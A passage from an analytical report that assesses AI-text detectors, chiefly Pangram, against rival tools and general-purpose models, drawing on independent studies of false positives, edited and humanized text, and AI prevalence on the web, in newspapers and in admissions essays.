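| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.75% / 0.75% | 2.18% / 3.25% | 1.00% / 4.00% |
| Blog posts | 199 | 0.00% / 0.38% | 0.00% / 0.69% | 0.50% / 2.38% |
| News articles | 460 | 0.08% / 0.17% | 0.26% / 0.43% | 1.00% / 0.75% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0.00% / 0.00% | 0.13% / 0.00% | 0.00% / 0.00% |
| Novel excerpts | 967 | 0.00% / 0.00% | 0.25% / 0.20% | 0.45% / 0.95% |

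Pangram did best or tied for best in every genre. All three detectors did worst on reviews, which are short, and Pangram's false alarm rate on them was 50 to 75 times its advertised rate of 1 in 10,000.

These figures, however, come from thresholds chosen with knowledge of which texts were AI-written. Pangram's best threshold was about 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and no customer would know to set those in advance. With an ordinary threshold of 0.5 for all texts, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human texts but missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI texts, depending on the model that wrote them. At that threshold, GPTZero missed fewer AI texts than Pangram for three of the four models, but it wrongly flagged about 14 human texts.

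Jabarian and Imas tested passages of under 50 words separately. At that length, Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of Amazon reviews and 2.5% of restaurant reviews as AI-written, but no blog posts or news items. Its worst result was missing 22% of the short news items by Claude Opus 4, but that looks like two texts out of nine. These results don't affect users of Pangram 4, which doesn't accept texts that short.

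### Fixing the false alarm rate first

A school or website usually knows how many false accusations it can tolerate before it knows anything about detectors, so Jabarian and Imas base their main comparison on that limit. The buyer sets a cap on the false positive rate. The tester then adjusts each detector's threshold to stay within the cap and compares how much AI text each one misses.

| Cap on false positives | Pangram misses | Originality.ai misses | GPTZero misses | RoBERTa misses |
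|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 97.8% |
| 1% | 0.14% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 99.6% |
| 0.5% | 0.23% | 10.2% | 100% | 99.8% |

Only Pangram met the 0.5% cap while still detecting nearly all the AI texts. Originality.ai missed a tenth of them, including almost a quarter of those written by Claude Opus 4.

GPTZero's 100% miss rate depends on about five human texts. The 0.5% cap allows 9 false alarms in 1,992 human texts, and GPTZero had 14. Its scores are nearly all-or-nothing, and those 14 texts all scored above 0.9, so moving the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 made no difference. GPTZero could have met the cap only by flagging nothing. With slightly different human texts, it might have met the cap and missed about 1.4% of the AI texts, so the gap between Pangram and Originality.ai is the more trustworthy part of the table.

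The RoBERTa detector in the Chicago test flagged 95% of the human texts at a threshold of 0.5. The underlying model probably isn't to blame, because another RoBERTa detector beat Pangram 4 on the DetectRL benchmark. The Chicago detector had been trained on the output of GPT-2, which is six years older than the models in the test. Pangram's detector could become similarly inaccurate if the company stopped retraining it.

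A cap of 0.5% is strict by the standards of the other detectors, but it is fifty times the 0.01% that Pangram advertises. Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, and Pangram then missed about 1.5% of AI texts. But a single error in 1,992 texts is a rate of 0.05%, so their collection is far too small to show whether a detector meets that cap.

Some of the texts were also too easy to classify. Certain old novels in the collection have no full stops, which raises the average reading level of the human excerpts to a nonsensical grade 45, compared with about grade 10 for the AI versions. A detector could sort some of those pairs by punctuation alone, and novels make up half the human texts. One of the very short AI texts is Claude Sonnet 4's refusal to write a joke about people with dwarfism, which is easy to tell apart from a human blog post. Flaws like these make every detector look more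 accurate, so they cast more doubt on the error rates than on the ranking.

The bigger limitation is age, because Jabarian and Imas tested a May 2025 version of Pangram on AI models from around the same time. They expected their results to go out of date and called for regular public audits, similar to the stress tests regulators run on banks.

### When general-purpose models do the detecting

Since then, AI models not trained as detectors have become good at identifying AI text. In September 2026 the testing company Vals AI compared them with specialized detectors on 494 documents, half written by humans and half AI rewrites. The documents were private, so no model could have learned the answers in training. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 98.38% and GPT-6 Astra scored 95.75%, according to Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*. Each score is the average of the success rates on human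 and AI texts, which works out to 8 mistakes for Opus and 21 for Astra.

That test was small, and its AI half consisted of rewrites meant to preserve the author's voice, which made it harder than a test on text that an AI model writes from scratch. In November, Desai and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, followed it up with a test on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, including student essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and academic writing. They gave each general-purpose model one document and one prompt. The model had to list its evidence with quotations and then estimate how much of the prose was AI-written. They counted a document as AI if the estimate was half or more.

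Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught about 97% of the fully AI texts. Of 9,687 English documents that the researchers trusted to be human-written, Pangram flagged none as AI and Carbon flagged one.

This study is not independent of Pangram. Bradley Emi, the company's co-founder, is one of the study's authors, and several of the others have written papers with Pangram's staff. Another author works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, so the makers of both detectors that tied had someone on the team. I would worry more about this if the results helped Pangram, but a paper showing that a general-purpose model does the same job is hardly good publicity for a company that sells a specialized one.

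An earlier test by three of the same researchers also makes the result more believable. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had five people with a lot of experience of AI writing judge 300 articles. Their majority vote was wrong about one article, and Pangram's was the only detector tested that did about as well.

The 97% means that Pangram 4.1 missed about 3% of AI texts, roughly nine times the 0.34% the company reports for version 4 in its own tests. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since Desai and colleagues counted a document as human whenever Pangram put its AI share below half. But a buyer should probably expect a miss rate closer to 3% than to 0.34% on texts that Pangram didn't choose.

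Pangram had some trouble with stories that people wrote in their own words from an AI model's ideas. In a smaller sample, it judged 96% of these correctly. Judging by the percentages, there were probably 50 such stories, which would mean it got two wrong. Those two writers may have stuck too closely to the model's phrasing. The detector may also respond partly to what a text is about. If so, students who brainstorm with an AI model, as many teachers allow, run a higher risk of a false alarm even if they write every sentence themselves.

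Because the 24 collections are public, any of the detectors might have been trained on them. Desai and colleagues checked this with 1,000 news articles published after all the models came out. Pangram labeled 812 of them human, and Carbon flagged 0.5% of those, or about four. That rate is roughly fifty times Carbon's false alarm rate on the older texts. Either Carbon makes more mistakes on recent writing or it caught AI articles that Pangram missed, and the only way to find out is to ask the journalists. The check can't reveal Pangram's own false alarms, because it treats Pangram's labels as correct.

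### The price of a scan

General-purpose models have quickly become better at detecting AI text. On the smaller sample, GPT-4o, from 2024, judged the prose correctly 55% of the time, barely better than chance. GPT-5.2 reached 75% in 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94% in 2026. Across 61 models, general capability and detection accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. Pangram therefore has to pay for each improvement to its detector while competing with models that improve as a side effect of work AI companies are already doing.

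They can also be cheaper. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents, averaging 751 words, at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1.

There are two reasons to doubt the fourteenfold difference in cost. The $27 is the price of Sol, but Carbon was the model that matched Pangram on the full collection with a single false alarm. The $376 assumes Pangram's standard price of 5 cents per 100 words, while the fees that Jabarian and Imas list for 2025 come to about 5 cents per 1,000 words. At the older price, Pangram would cost about $38 per 1,000 documents, only modestly more than Sol. Either Pangram raised its price tenfold or one of the two papers gives the wrong figure. Large customers may also negotiate a discount.

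Another advantage of general-purpose models is that they can give reasons. Goldbach complains that detection software produces a number without explaining why it flagged a text, and Spero has described his own detector as essentially a black box, according to The Decoder. A teacher could show a student the passages that Carbon or Sol quoted and discuss them. However, the reasons a model gives aren't necessarily what led to its verdict. Different models mostly cited the same evidence but agreed less about which piece was decisive.

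### How much a perfect score proves

Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human documents. This doesn't prove that its false positive rate is below 1 in 10,000, because a detector with a higher rate could easily have flagged none of them too.

If a detector's false positive rate is *p* and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes no mistakes on *n* human texts is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

A detector with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 38% chance of a perfect score on 9,687 texts. At 1 in 5,000 the chance is 14%, and at about 1 in 3,200 it falls to 5%, the point at which statisticians conventionally start to rule rates out. For *n* texts and an error rate of *p*, the chance of a perfect score is about e^(−*np*). Since e^(−3) is about 5%, the cutoff is at *np* = 3, which gives the 3/*n* limit that statisticians call the rule of three.

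So the Maryland result shows that Pangram's false alarm rate on such texts is probably below 1 in 3,200. This is very good, and far better than the detectors of 2023 could manage, but the true rate could still be three times the advertised one. The result also doesn't establish whether Pangram or Carbon has the lower rate, because Carbon's single false alarm is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 2,000.

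Confirming a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 human texts without a single false alarm. A detector that is better than advertised could still fail this test. If the true rate were 1 in 24,000, as Pangram reports for version 4, there would be a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in 30,000 texts. A fairer test would use several hundred thousand texts and allow for a few errors. At $376 per 1,000 documents, testing 200,000 would cost about $75,000, a large expense for a university department but a small fraction of the $50 million Pangram has just raised.

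Besides money, testers need texts that are certainly human-written and absent from Pangram's training data, which rules out much of what is online.

### Users who went looking for mistakes

*Scanning for Pangram errors* avoided this problem by using 45 old books and magazines that didn't seem to exist in digital form, so Pangram shouldn't have been able to memorize them. The moderator who wrote it bought the copies, scanned the pages and used software from the AI company Mistral to turn the images into text.

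The books came to 2,883,616 words, which Pangram divided into 8,029 segments. It labeled one segment AI-generated and three AI-assisted. All four contained text that Mistral's software had made up, including a table in Chinese where *Double Duty Nurse* had a blank page. So Pangram raised no false alarms and detected some AI text that the tester hadn't known was there.

By the rule of three, no errors in 8,029 segments would put the false positive rate below about 1 in 2,700. But the rule assumes independent errors, and segments of the same book share an author, a subject and a style. If Pangram's mistakes are concentrated on a few writers, the effective sample size is closer to 45 than to 8,029, and the upper bound rises toward 3/45, or 1 in 15. The moderator also submitted whole books, which makes false positives less likely than with short excerpts, as in deBoer's case. The scan is good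 evidence against the theory that Pangram memorizes old books, which it was meant to test, but weaker evidence about the false positive rate.

A scan of the discussion forum LessWrong has the opposite strengths. In *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, Ruby (2026) picked 1,226 passages by 658 people, all from before 2020, that seemed likely to trigger the detector. Pangram didn't label any of them AI-generated or AI-assisted, nor did it flag any of another 631 passages from 2020 to 2022. Including so many authors made the test more likely to catch the few whose style Pangram might mistake for AI, and choosing difficult passages makes the result stronger evidence. But LessWrong is public, so Pangram may have trained on it. The forum also uses Pangram to enforce its rules on AI writing, though Ruby stood to win a bounty by proving the detector wrong.

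Brinsa (2026), in *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick*, reports dividing Melville's novel into blocks, running each through Pangram and finding that it labeled 44% of the book as AI. That would be around 90,000 words of false positives in one novel. By contrast, the moderator found none in almost three million words, and Jabarian and Imas found none in 1,000 excerpts from old novels at the ordinary threshold.

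Bad luck can't explain a difference that large. There may have been a problem with the blocks, the formatting or the version of the detector, or Pangram may have a real problem with this book. Very famous texts misled older detectors based on perplexity, so the second explanation can't be dismissed. *Moby-Dick* is free online, and anyone with a Pangram subscription could repeat the test in an afternoon.

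## Tests on edited, imitative and disguised text

Pangram made few mistakes when independent testers gave it texts written wholly by humans or wholly by AI. Many of the texts that worry teachers and editors are less clear-cut. A person may have written a draft that an AI model then revised, or an AI model may have written everything and someone tried to make it sound human.

AI editing leaves different traces in a text than AI generation does. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, a study by Boston University researchers, compared about 45,000 human and AI-generated texts with 273,420 human texts that AI models had edited. The generated texts used a wider range of words than the human ones and used them more evenly. Editing widened the range only slightly and made word use less even. The clearest sign of editing was a change in the share of words that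 carry content, as opposed to words like "the" and "of", but that share hardly helped to identify generated text.

A detector trained only on wholly AI-generated text may misjudge edited text. Pangram trains its detector on both, but edited text is still much harder to classify. Thai and colleagues report that in the company's own tests, EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy, far better than the other detectors they tried.

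Turnitin seems to have a similar problem. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports that the researcher Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 sample essays through it and found that detectors may overstate minor AI use and understate heavy use.

### Imitations of particular authors

Epoch AI ran a test in which AI models imitated particular authors. It collected 495 human passages of about 500 words, all from before 2022, by 99 established authors. The passages were split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then each wrote one imitation of every author, on a subject the model chose. For each imitation, the model also wrote a plain passage on the same subject from a short prompt, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", which gave 297 passages of each kind.

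Both passages in a pair come from the same model and cover the same subject, so if a detector catches the plain one and misses the imitative one, the imitation is the likely reason.

The detectors were the versions available in June 2026, which for Pangram was 3.3.2.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 (3.8%) |
| Plain AI passages missed, of 297 | 0 | 2 (0.7%) | 1 (0.3%) |
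| Imitations missed, of 297 | 30 (10.1%) | 32 (10.8%) | 53 (17.8%) |
| Imitations missed if "mixed" counts as caught | 18 (6.1%) | 26 (8.8%) | 53 (17.8%) |

Pangram correctly classified all 792 human and plain AI passages but missed a tenth of the imitations. GPTZero did about as well, with a difference of two passages that could easily be chance. The lead Pangram had over GPTZero in the Chicago comparison mostly disappeared in this test.

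The last two rows differ because Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return a "mixed" verdict. Epoch AI counted this as a miss on AI text, because none of the passages was partly human. It would have counted "mixed" on human text as a false alarm, but neither detector returned that verdict there. A reader using Pangram who treated "mixed" as a reason to look more closely would have caught 12 more of the imitations without suspecting any more of the human authors. Human text can also be marked "mixed", though, as the older application essays in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* showed.

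Pangram missed 1 of 99 imitations in fiction, 4 of 99 in blogging and 25 of 99 in science, so the overall rate of one in ten isn't a good forecast for any particular reader. Sixteen of the 30 misses came from Gemini's 33 scientific passages. Without those passages, the miss rate would have been 14 in 264, or 5.3%.

The strict conventions of scientific prose may leave less room for an AI model's usual patterns, but they can't fully explain the missed imitations, because Pangram caught all 99 of the plain scientific passages. The detector's version probably matters too. In Pangram's own tests, version 3.3.2 missed about ten times as many Gemini texts as version 4, so a newer detector might do much better on the same imitations. Epoch AI's figures can't show whether it would. The sample is also small. With 33 passages, the true miss rate for Gemini's scientific imitations could be anywhere from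 about 30% to 65%.

### Human writing that an AI model revised

The most alarming numbers about edited text come from *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, a University of Notre Dame study by Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026). The researchers took 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013 to 2015 and 336 from 2023 to 2025. They had Gemini 3 Flash produce new versions and ran all the texts through Pangram 3.2, counting a score of 0.5 or more as a flag.

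| Share that Pangram 3.2 flagged | 2013–2015 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 14.9% |
| Rewritten by Gemini from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 80.1% |
| Rewritten by Gemini with the article to hand | 80.1% | 82.1% |
| Written by Gemini from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% |

The 64.4% for the older abstracts is more informative than the 80.1% for the newer ones. Pangram had flagged some of the newer abstracts before Gemini edited them, and some of their authors may well have used AI. The older abstracts can't have involved ChatGPT, and Pangram flagged none of them before the edits, so Gemini's changes must explain the later flags.

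Karr and colleagues use the versions Gemini made from the abstract alone, which they call "light" edits, to represent the kind of help that guidelines allow. But they asked Gemini to make each abstract "sound better and more human-like" and to change at least something, without restricting it to grammar. They acknowledge that the results are closer to light rewriting than to correction.

Version 3.0 counted a score of 0.52 as light editing, so a score of 0.5 wasn't necessarily a verdict of "AI-generated". If version 3.2 used a similar scale, Pangram would have reported some of these flags as light assistance, which is a fair description of what happened. It would not have done so for all of them, because at least a quarter of the rewritten older abstracts scored 1.000, the top of the scale.

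The flag rates also varied by subject. After Gemini rewrote the newer abstracts, Pangram flagged 92.4% of those in theology and 69.9% of those in computer science. Abstracts with long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher. Karr and colleagues calculated this link on originals and rewrites together, so it may partly reflect the words Gemini tends to add and doesn't necessarily show that Pangram mistakes academic prose for AI writing. Pangram flagged none of the 152 older abstracts in political science and theology.

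A stricter test of light editing gave a much lower figure. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) used human-written peer reviews, in which scientists assess each other's papers, from 2017 or earlier. The researchers told AI models to improve the reviews' grammar, flow and clarity while preserving the meaning and technical content, and discarded any result more than 1.25 times as long as the original.

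Of the reviews polished by five of the more recent AI models, Pangram 3.0 labeled 74.7% "human", about 22% "mixed" and 3.1% "AI". It labeled all of the unpolished reviews "human". A reviewer's risk of an "AI" label depended a lot on the model they used, at 0.5% with GPT-5 and 5.5% with Qwen 3, a Chinese open-weight model.

Two studies of Pangram's detector on human writing edited by AI thus found flag rates of 3.1% and 64.4%. They used different versions of the detector, kinds of text and definitions of a flag, but the instructions to the AI model probably matter most. When Saha and colleagues loosened their instructions, for example by attaching the paper under review or no longer telling the model to preserve content, the share of reviews that Pangram labeled "AI" rose to around 20%. The models had also begun to add new points. Someone who asks for a polish and doesn't reread the result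 closely might not notice criticisms they never made.

Even a 3.1% rate would lead to many wrongful accusations if people treated the label as proof. Saha and colleagues calculate that at NeurIPS, a large AI conference with more than 75,000 reviews in 2025, a rate of 3% would mean 2,250 wrongful accusations. That assumes every reviewer used AI to polish their writing. If a third of them did, there would be about 750.

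*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) tested the reverse case, in which people revised abstracts that an AI model had written. After the revisions, Pangram no longer classified the text as AI in 18% of cases when the editors didn't know where the draft came from, and in 23% when they did, a difference that could be due to chance. The remaining AI verdicts are correct by the company's definition, because its "AI-generated" category includes text that a model drafted, though a scholar who replaced most of the sentences might disagree.

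### Text that went through a humanizer

Published results on humanized text range from almost total failure to almost total success. Karr and colleagues put all their abstracts through one commercial humanizer. The share that Pangram 3.2 flagged fell from 80.6% to 1.5% for Gemini's versions of the older abstracts, and from 86.5% to 3.4% for its versions of the newer ones.

After the humanizer had processed the abstracts, Pangram's verdicts barely distinguished Gemini's rewrites from the originals. Among the newer papers, Pangram flagged 3.6% of the humanized abstracts that Gemini had rewritten from the abstract alone and 3.3% of the humanized originals.

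Saha and colleagues ran entirely AI-written peer reviews through a humanizer from the same company. Pangram 3.0 labeled 44.6% of them "AI" and 48.2% "mixed", so only 7.2% passed as human. The table also includes the company's own result for version 4.

| | Saha and colleagues | Karr and colleagues | Pangram's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Pangram 3.0 | Pangram 3.2 | Pangram 4 |
| Text | Peer reviews, about 350 words | Abstracts, about 230 words after the humanizer | AI texts |
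| Humanizers | 1 | 1, from the same company | 13 |
| Caught | 44.6% as "AI", 92.8% with "mixed" | 1.5% and 3.4% | 98.83% |

The detector's version explains at least part of the gap between the last two columns. Karr and colleagues tested version 3.2, which did badly on humanized text even by Pangram's account. The company says that version 3.3 caught twice as many commercially humanized texts, so version 3.2 can't have caught more than half of the texts in that comparison.

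But the version can't be the only reason, because version 3.0 is older than 3.2 and did far better on text from the same brand of humanizer. Part of the gap comes from how the results were counted, since Saha and colleagues reported "mixed" verdicts separately and Karr and colleagues used a single cutoff. Even without the "mixed" verdicts, Saha and colleagues' figure of 44.6% is at least 13 times what Karr and colleagues found.

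Text length probably isn't the main reason either, because Pangram 3.2 caught about 97% of Gemini's own abstracts before they went through the humanizer. That leaves the kind of writing and the humanizer, which its maker could have updated between the two experiments. Neither study varied these separately.

It is also unclear whether the company's 98.83% counts verdicts of "mixed". The Decoder describes the figure as the rate at which version 4 catches "the AI component" of humanized text. If it includes mixed verdicts, it is comparable with the 92.8% in the table, not the 44.6%, and version 4 looks like a moderate improvement on 3.0 instead of a huge one.

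Scanning all 1,926 of Karr and colleagues' humanized rewrites with version 4 would settle much of this question, and would cost between $200 and $300 at Pangram's list price. If version 4 caught most of them, the difference in versions would explain the conflicting results. If it caught 5%, Pangram's results on its 13 humanizers would be a poor guide to the one Karr and colleagues used.

Past results give some reason to expect any high score to fall. Masrour (2025), in *Pangram can now detect AI humanizers*, announced a detector that caught over 90% of high-quality humanized text. Sixteen months later, the company's comparison of versions 3.2 and 3.3 implied a rate of 50% or less for version 3.2. The two tests surely used different texts, but that is part of the problem, because makers of humanizers adapt to detectors while an old test set stays the same. An investor should read 98.83% as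 the score in July 2026, not as a lasting property of the product.

Pangram has also deliberately let some humanized text through. It says it has built internal models that catch such text with near-perfect accuracy, but hasn't released them because they flag more human writing. Customers who mainly want to catch cheats have therefore been paying for a more lenient detector than Pangram could offer.

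Karr and colleagues conclude that honest students who use AI to edit their work run a higher risk of punishment than cheats who use a humanizer. Their results support this, but those of Saha and colleagues show the opposite, with Pangram labeling about 3% of the honestly polished reviews "AI" and 44.6% of the disguised ones. The unfairness therefore exists for at least one version of the detector and one kind of editing, but it doesn't hold for AI detection in general.

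Honest writers who polish their own reviews with AI can also be tempted to use a humanizer to protect themselves. When such reviews were humanized, the share labeled "AI" rose from 3.0% to 3.6% with Pangram and from 3.0% to 65.6% with GPTZero.

### Whether a flag on edited text is a mistake

Most of the disagreement about edited text is about what should count as an error. Here is an invented paragraph from a longer essay by a student who is still learning English:

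> In my region the rain come later since ten years. Farmers who was planting in April now are waiting until June, and if they guess wrong they lose the seeds. My uncle guessed wrong two times. After that he did not trust the calendar anymore, he looked only at the ants.

The student asks an AI model to correct the grammar and gets this:

> In my region, the rain has been coming later for ten years. Farmers who used to plant in April now wait until June, and if they guess wrong, they lose the seeds. My uncle guessed wrong twice. After that, he stopped trusting the calendar and looked only at the ants.

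If Pangram labels the second version "AI-generated", the label is wrong, because the uncle, the ants, the order of the sentences and most of the words are the student's. It would be wrong under any school's rules, although the student might have broken a strict one.

Pangram counts grammar fixes as light assistance, so "AI-assisted" would be the correct label for text whose grammar was fixed with AI. The company's view is that a detector that reports this assistance is working correctly, and that readers should decide whether the assistance was allowed.

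The label "human" would also be defensible, since Pangram's announcement of version 3.0 defined human text as written without "significant" AI assistance. Pangram concedes that drawing these lines is "more of an art than a science". When version 3.0 came out, subscribers saw lightly assisted text labeled as such, while free users saw it labeled "human". Free users also saw moderately assisted text labeled "AI-generated", which could be seriously misleading if a person had written the draft.

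Readers may still not learn what they want to know from a correct label. A geography teacher probably wants to know whether the student understands how farmers respond to late rain. Pangram can't help with that, and the company itself says the detector can't infer where an idea came from. But an English teacher who set the essay to test the student's use of the past tense would learn what they needed from the same label.

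Karr and colleagues interpret their result in two ways. If a school bans generative AI, Gemini's rewrites count as AI text, so Pangram correctly flagged 64.4% of the older ones and missed the other 35.6%. If the school lets students polish their own work with AI, 64.4% is the risk that a student who followed the rules gets flagged. Karr and colleagues rightly insist that this isn't a false positive rate, because the text is no longer purely human. The paper's conclusion is much less careful, saying that detectors "punish acceptable AI-assisted editing".

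Saha and colleagues start from the rules of scientific conferences, many of which allow reviewers to polish their reviews with AI but not to generate them. Under such a rule, an "AI" label on a polished review is a false positive, and a rate of 3.1% is too high to act on. Under a complete ban, polished reviews break the rules, but Pangram labels 74.7% of them "human", so most violations go undetected. Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences can't currently enforce a rule that permits only polishing.

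This is convincing if an organizer decides the case on the label alone. It is less convincing if the label only prompts the organizer to ask for the reviewer's original draft, since someone who only polished a review may well still have it. Pangram 3.0 also labeled 97% or more of the fully AI-written reviews "AI", so most of the reviewers an organizer contacted would have submitted generated reviews, at least where such reviews are reasonably common.

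The company's answer to the 3.1% error rate is version 4, which made about an eighteenth as many of these errors as version 3 on polished student essays. Those essays were probably an easier test than the peer reviews, because Grammarly had polished some of the essays, and Saha and colleagues found that version 3.0 had little trouble with Grammarly-style edits. If version 4 improved by the same factor on the peer reviews, it would wrongly label about 0.17% of them, or 1 in 580 instead of 1 in 32, but that is only a guess.

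Version 4, however, has a single "AI-assisted" label, which can apply both to the student's corrected verbs and to a thorough restyling of someone else's essay. A teacher who allows corrections but forbids such restyling has to compare the essay with an earlier draft.

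## What the detector finds in published writing

In most of the experiments so far, the testers knew who or what had written each text, often because they had asked an AI model to write it. Nobody has a list of correct answers for published writing. People still run Pangram's detector on it to decide whether a particular author used AI or to estimate how common AI writing is, and the detector is much better suited to the second task.

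### One web page in ten

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 490,000 English-language web pages through Open Pangram, a free research version of EditLens. They took 10,000 random pages from each of 49 snapshots, dated January 2021 to July 2026, in Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that saves a snapshot of the web about once a month. Open Pangram scores a page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and they counted pages that scored 0.2 or more, which include pages that an AI model substantially edited. In July 2026, 10% of the sampled pages scored that high.

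Many pages in that sample are older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after its release, the share was 35%. That figure is less certain, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and sites that date their pages may use AI more or less than sites that don't.

Open Pangram flagged about 1% of the pages in snapshots from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and nearly all of those flags must be wrong. This false positive rate is about a hundred times the one Pangram advertises for its commercial detector, which flagged very few of the old pages.

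The false positive rate also varied by type of site. In 2021 and 2022, Open Pangram flagged 1.07% of pages on .com addresses and about 0.3% on .gov addresses. By the first half of 2026, the .com rate had risen to 9.35%, an increase far too large for false positives to explain. The .gov rate had risen to 0.76%, but only 5 pages were flagged in each period, out of 1,526 in the earlier one and 669 in the later one. This is not good evidence that American government websites have started using AI writing.

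Some evidence for the overall trend doesn't depend on a detector. Bestvater and colleagues counted features that AI models are known to overuse, on pages published after ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, and the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction rose from 0.9 to 2.4. People can pick up these habits too, so the counts can't confirm the 10% figure, but they make it unlikely that the trend is just a result of detector errors.

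The methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* compares the free detector with the commercial one, Pangram 3.3, on 62,370 pages. The two agreed on 96% of them, but that figure overstates how closely they match. Most web pages are human-written, so two detectors that flagged a few pages at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61 out of 1.

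If both detectors flagged about the same number of pages, those two figures imply that each flagged around 5.5% of them. Both flagged about 3.5% of the pages, and only one of the two flagged another 4%. So when at least one detector flagged a page, the other disagreed more often than not. Their totals were still reasonably close, because the pages that only one detector flagged roughly canceled out. (The closeness is also partly by design, since Pew Research Center chose the threshold of 0.2 to bring the free version into line with Pangram 3.3.)

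### Newspapers and a second opinion

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram 2.0 labeled 5.2% of them "AI" and 3.9% "mixed", or 9.1% in total. Spero and Emi co-wrote the study, so it is not an independent audit of their product.

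Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3% at smaller newspapers. It flagged 27.7% of weather reports and 5.2% of articles about crime and the law. One outlet, the *Argonaut*, consisted entirely of AI-generated articles by reporters who don't seem to exist. Of 200 flagged articles from different newspapers, only seven disclosed the use of AI.

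Russell and colleagues also checked facts in 100 articles that Pangram labeled "AI" and 100 that it labeled "human". They found made-up or incorrect claims in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. Pangram doesn't check facts, so this is some evidence that its labels reflect a real difference in how people produced the articles. But part of the gap could exist because flagged articles come disproportionately from small papers, which have fewer editors to catch mistakes.

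The researchers picked ten reporters with several flagged articles each and collected about 20,000 pieces they had written over the years. Pangram flagged almost none of the pieces from before ChatGPT's release, but it flagged 15.7% of those from 2023, 36.1% from 2024 and 40.4% from 2025. If it had mistaken these reporters' style for AI writing, it should have flagged their older work too. Because the ten were chosen for having several flagged articles, their rates can't be generalized to other reporters.

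To check directly for false positives, the study used opinion pieces from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*. Pangram flagged 5 of the 5,029 published before December 2022, counting "mixed" as a flag. That rate of 0.10%, with a 95% range of 0.04% to 0.23%, is a hundred times the 0.001% Pangram had reported for news, but still far below 9.1%. If the same rate applied to the 2025 articles, about 170 of the 17,059 flags would be wrong, or about 1%. At the top of the range, about 390 would be wrong.

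Russell and colleagues then got a second opinion from GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labeled "AI" and half "human".

| | GPTZero: human | GPTZero: AI or mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: human (500) | 490 | 10 |
| Pangram: AI (500) | 108 | 392 |

The two detectors disagreed about more than a fifth of the articles that Pangram had labeled "AI". The study suggests that they treat mixed text differently, but that can't fully explain the disagreement, because the sample left out everything Pangram had labeled "mixed" and GPTZero's own "mixed" verdicts counted as AI. In all 108 disagreements, therefore, GPTZero labeled an article human that Pangram had labeled AI.

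Pangram is probably right about most of the 108. The old opinion pieces suggest that it wrongly flags about 1 article in 100, or around 5 of the 500. But those pieces were essays in three national papers, and nobody has run the same check on weather reports in small local papers, which are a different kind of writing.

The disagreement between the detectors makes little difference to the overall estimate. Excluding the articles that Pangram labeled "mixed", GPTZero's results would put the AI share of the whole collection at about 5.9% of articles, compared with Pangram's 5.2%. But Pangram had labeled nearly a third of the articles in that 5.9% "human", so a reporter's reputation could depend on which detector an editor uses.

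### Admissions essays and the "mixed" label

The September 2026 study *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* covers 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. Half come from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and they are an unusually good set of older texts to check against. Each applicant wrote at least five essays of 250 to 500 words and signed a statement that they had received no prohibited help. From 2023, the statement also ruled out generative AI.

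In 2025, the study's main detector, GPTZero, labeled at least one essay "AI" with high confidence for 56% of applicants. Pangram 3.1, which the researchers used as a check on the same essays, did so for 45.9%. The study's other main finding was similar with either detector. Among otherwise similar applicants, each AI-labeled essay was associated with a chance of admission that was 1.5 percentage points lower using GPTZero's labels and 1.6 points lower using Pangram's.

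Pangram's results on the older applications depend heavily on which label counts as a flag:

| Year of application | Applicants with an "AI" essay | Applicants with an "AI" or "mixed" essay | Essays labeled "AI" or "mixed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.2% | 6.3% | 1.4% |
| 2021 | 0.4% | 7.2% | 1.6% |
| 2022 | 0.5% | 11.9% | 2.8% |
| 2025 | 45.9% | 63.0% | 34.5% |

The study reports this gap without explaining it, but Pangram's labeling method suggests a reason. The detector labels a human essay "AI" only if it is wrong about most of the text, but an error on one passage can be enough for the label "mixed". Version 3.1 can pick out passages of about 75 words, so a typical essay in the study contains around five.

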